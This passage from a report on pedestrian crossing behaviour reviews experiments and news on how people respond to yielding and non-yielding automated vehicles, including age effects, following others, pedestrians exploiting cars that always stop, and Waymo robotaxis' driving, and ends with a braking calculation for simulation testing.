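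A car may also slow down for some other reason. Martín Serrano, Méndez Blanco and colleagues (2024), in *Cross-cultural analysis of pedestrian group behaviour influence on crossing decisions*, included such a case in a virtual-reality experiment with 30 people. Their automated vehicle did one of three things:

- approached at 18 km/h, braked at 1.8 m/s² and stopped before the crosswalk
- approached at 30 km/h, braked at 5 m/s² and stopped before the crosswalk
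- approached at 30 km/h, braked at 1.8 m/s² and stopped only after passing the crosswalk

In the last case, the car would still be moving at about 24 km/h when it reached the crosswalk. Measured by the car's distance, people entered the lane earliest when the car approached slowly and braked gently, and latest when it did not yield, so on average they could tell the manoeuvres apart. The experiment cannot show whether they relied more on speed or braking, because the slow approach and the gentle stop always occurred together.

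The dangerous case to test is a pedestrian who mistakes a vehicle's braking for an invitation to cross. A simulated pedestrian with exact readings of the vehicle's motion and a fixed gap threshold will not make that mistake, however often the test is repeated. Tian, Wei and colleagues (2023), in *Interacting with Yielding Vehicles*, argue that existing pedestrian models give distorted results because they neglect yielding vehicles.

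### Following others into the road

Martín Serrano and colleagues also tested whether people follow other pedestrians. Virtual pedestrians waited on both sides of the crosswalk. In some trials they stepped out when the car was 25 m away and had not started to brake. In others they stepped out one second after it had stopped. The team recorded how far away the car was when the participant entered its lane.

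The 15 participants in Alcalá de Henares, Spain, stepped into the road earlier when the virtual pedestrians were daring, even when the car did not yield. The 15 participants in Sydney did so only when the car approached slowly and braked gently. Participants often reported feeling less safe with daring companions, but still tended to cross in the same gap.

None of the social forces described earlier produces this behaviour. A nearby person repels the pedestrian, or attracts them if the two are friends, but does not affect whether the pedestrian judges a gap to be safe. In the shared-space model by Prédhumeau and colleagues, all members of a group make the same decision, but a stranger standing beside them does not join in. Martín Serrano and colleagues cite earlier research in which people diverted attention from the traffic to other pedestrians and assessed the danger less than when they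 were alone. Following makes the awareness problem worse because the follower may be watching the person in front instead of the car.

In the experiment, the Spanish participants also entered significantly earlier than the Australian ones in six of the nine combinations of braking and companions, at a lenient 90% confidence level. This is weak evidence of a difference between the two countries, because there were only 15 people in each place and the headsets differed. Martín Serrano and colleagues also cite a field comparison of people at red lights, in which the Japanese were half as likely as the French to be influenced by what others did. A tester could model this influence as a probability of following others, but would have to measure it separately in each place.

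The models also mostly leave out pedestrians' habit of looking at the driver. *Pedestrians' road crossing behaviour in front of automated vehicles* (Razmi Rad, Homem de Almeida Correia and Hagenzieker, 2020) cites a small field experiment in which people were less willing to cross if the driver seemed distracted, and eye contact made the encounter calmer. The City of San Antonio's *Driverless Cars Have Come to San Antonio* (2026) raises the question of how people should deal with a robotaxi that has no driver to make eye contact with. A model fitted to encounters with human drivers may therefore reproduce decisions that depended on a glance or a nod, even though it doesn't include those signals.

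### Age and walking speed

In Helbing and Molnár's distribution of desired speeds, which has a mean of 1.34 m/s, about 70% of pedestrians want to walk faster than 1.2 m/s, the speed that signal-controlled crossings in the UK and US require. Older people are much slower. Webb, Bell and colleagues (2017), in *Crossing the road in time*, analysed 31,015 walking speed measurements from 10,249 people in England aged 60 and over, and only 10% were fast enough. Someone who walks at 0.8 m/s needs 8.8 s to cross a 7 m road, compared with 5.8 s for the Aalto pedestrian. Such a person also cannot make up for a car's late braking by suddenly walking at 2.1 m/s.

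A slower walking speed is easy to add to a model, but age also affects judgement, which is harder to model. *Developmental differences across the lifespan in the use of perceptual information* compared children, younger adults and older adults. The odds that an older adult accepted a gap of a given size were 0.45 times those of a child, although neither group differed significantly from younger adults. Older adults also discriminated less between gaps than younger adults did, accepting more of the short ones and fewer of the long ones.

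If a tester represented old age by raising the gap threshold, the simulated pedestrians would respond to long gaps roughly as real older pedestrians do. But they would almost never step out in front of a close car, which some real older pedestrians do. In the simulation described in *Street crossing behavior in younger and older pedestrians*, the older group had significantly more virtual crashes when cars drove at 50 km/h than at 30 km/h, while the younger group showed no significant increase.

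### Learning that the car will stop

Researchers could today, in principle, measure all the effects described so far and build them into a model. But people may also change their behaviour once they have lived with automated vehicles for a while. Millard-Ball used game theory in 2017 to argue that pedestrians will exploit these vehicles because they know the software stops for them and obeys the law.

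Suppose that going first saves a pedestrian 5 s, and that the pedestrian would accept a delay of a million seconds to avoid being hit. Going first is then worthwhile only if the chance of being hit is below 5 in a million. Nobody can be that sure that a human driver will stop, since the driver may be looking at a phone, so the pedestrian waits. If people come to believe that an automated vehicle always stops, the chance seems practically zero and going first is always worthwhile. The vehicle then has to give way to everybody, and on a busy street it may hardly move.

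Soni and Fox (2026), in *Pedestrians play chicken with an autonomous vehicle*, tested a proposed remedy in which the vehicle usually yields but has a small chance of not yielding. They had 27 people cross 20 times each in front of a real automated vehicle. For safety, the vehicle drove at no more than 0.2 m/s, and participants had to take small steps from tile to tile, which slowed them by a similar amount. A person on board could cut the power at any moment.

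The operator had to stop the vehicle three times. All three pedestrians said afterwards that they had been testing the operator on purpose, and that they would have been less aggressive without this safeguard. Millard-Ball predicted this behaviour, though the evidence here comes from only three people. The pedestrians went first in 57% of the conflicts, but this figure is a poor measure of their boldness because the experimenter started the vehicle closer after a pedestrian had won and further away after a pedestrian had lost, which pushed the results towards an even split.

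The best-fitting model gave a collision, or the vehicle coming uncomfortably close, a penalty equal to only 3 s of the pedestrian's time. Pedestrians had little to fear because the vehicle was slow and an operator was ready to stop it. The 3 s penalty is therefore unsuitable for simulating a car at 30 km/h.

### Are people already bolder in front of automated vehicles?

At TU Delft, Razmi Rad and colleagues had 60 people guide a figure on a computer screen across a road to catch a train. The cars approached at 40 km/h and were 3, 5 or 7 s away when the figure reached the roadside. Participants knew that black cars were automated and the others had human drivers. They crossed before the car had stopped in 70.0% of encounters with automated vehicles and 62.8% of those with conventional cars. The type of vehicle still had an effect when the researchers controlled for the gap and the presence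 of a zebra crossing.

In another part of the experiment, all the cars were automated and showed a green light if they were going to yield and a red one if they were not. Participants still crossed first in 69.2% of the encounters with a red light. The 720 encounters in this part included 17 crashes, 14 of them on a zebra crossing with the car 3 s away. The researchers concluded that the participants in these crashes had expected the car to stop. In a questionnaire afterwards, a quarter of participants said automated vehicles should stop for them everywhere.

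Surveys have found similar results. *Wait or cross?* lists an Australian survey in which 493 people reported a stronger intention to cross in front of automated vehicles than in front of human drivers. It also lists a Chinese survey of 589 people, in which those with greater trust were more willing to cross.

Field experiments do not agree with the Delft results. Razmi Rad and colleagues describe one in which 67 pedestrians met a car that appeared to have no driver, and mostly behaved as usual. In another, the gaps that 24 people accepted did not differ significantly between a vehicle that seemed to be automated and an ordinary one. Participants in Delft were in no danger from vehicles on a screen, so their choices may reflect what they believe about automated vehicles more than what they would risk. The field experiments are more realistic, but each was a brief encounter with an unfamiliar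 vehicle. Millard-Ball's prediction is about months of daily encounters, and none of this research followed people for that long, though Razmi Rad and colleagues did look for learning within their session and found none.

*Interaction-Aware Model Predictive Decision-Making for Socially-Compliant Autonomous Driving* (Varga, Brand and colleagues, 2025) shows that a vehicle that always stops for pedestrians can prolong encounters with them. In a simulator, 25 people met a vehicle that stopped for anyone near the road and two others that took account of whether the person wanted to cross. When participants hesitated and then let the vehicle go first, the encounter lasted 29.7 s on average with the vehicle that always stopped, and 16.1 s and 17.2 s with the others. Only five of the 24 people whose preferences were counted liked the always-stopping vehicle best, though one said they "felt safest"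 with it. The experiment does not show whether people would exploit such a vehicle, because the researchers told them beforehand whether to cross first or let it pass.

### Robotaxis that do not always stop

Millard-Ball's argument assumes that automated vehicles reliably give way. Reports about Waymo, which runs robotaxis in San Francisco and other US cities, suggest that people there may learn that the cars do not always do so. Ionescu (2024), in *Waymo Robotaxis Often Fail to Stop for Pedestrians*, reports that a Washington Post journalist recorded more than a dozen Waymo cars failing to stop in one week as he tried to cross. In an extract in Slashdot's *Should Waymo Robotaxis Always Stop for Pedestrians in Crosswalks?*, the same journalist writes that he could make one stop by darting into the street. Some of his friends found the cars too careful on quiet streets, others too aggressive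 around schools.

The cars' behavior also seems to be changing. According to WDEF's *Driverless Taxis Display Human-Like Behaviors on San Francisco Streets*, an engineering professor saw a Waymo creep forward before a pedestrian had finished crossing, which he had not seen such cars do before. The company said it wants its cars to be assertive so that they blend in and are more predictable. The Wall Street Journal's *Waymos Self Driving Cars Are Suddenly Behaving Like New York Cabbies* (2025) reports that the cars will now cross a double yellow line to get around a stopped delivery truck.

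These observations come from a few people and describe the cars more than the pedestrians. They suggest that a robotaxi may not stop for someone waiting at the kerb but probably will for someone who steps in front of it. If pedestrians learn this, they may become bolder, and a survey about trust would not detect the change. If the cars become more assertive, people may become more careful again.

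Such changes could alter a test result even if the software stays the same. For example, a car travelling at 10 m/s might start to brake half a second after a pedestrian steps out and have to stop before the crossing point.

| Gap at which the pedestrian steps out | Distance left for braking | Braking needed |
|---|---|---|
| 4 s | 35 m | 1.4 m/s² |
| 2 s | 15 m | 3.3 m/s² |
| 1.5 s | 10 m | 5 m/s² |

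When pedestrians need a gap of 4 s to cross, the car never brakes harder than 2.5 m/s², the threshold Wang and colleagues use for hard braking. Once pedestrians trust the car enough to step out at 2 s, it brakes hard every time. Most of the recordings used to set today's gap thresholds, such as the Milan video, show people in front of human drivers, so researchers cannot use them to tell how far the thresholds will change as trust grows. Recordings of people in front of robotaxis would be better, but they too could go out of date when the company changes how its cars drive.
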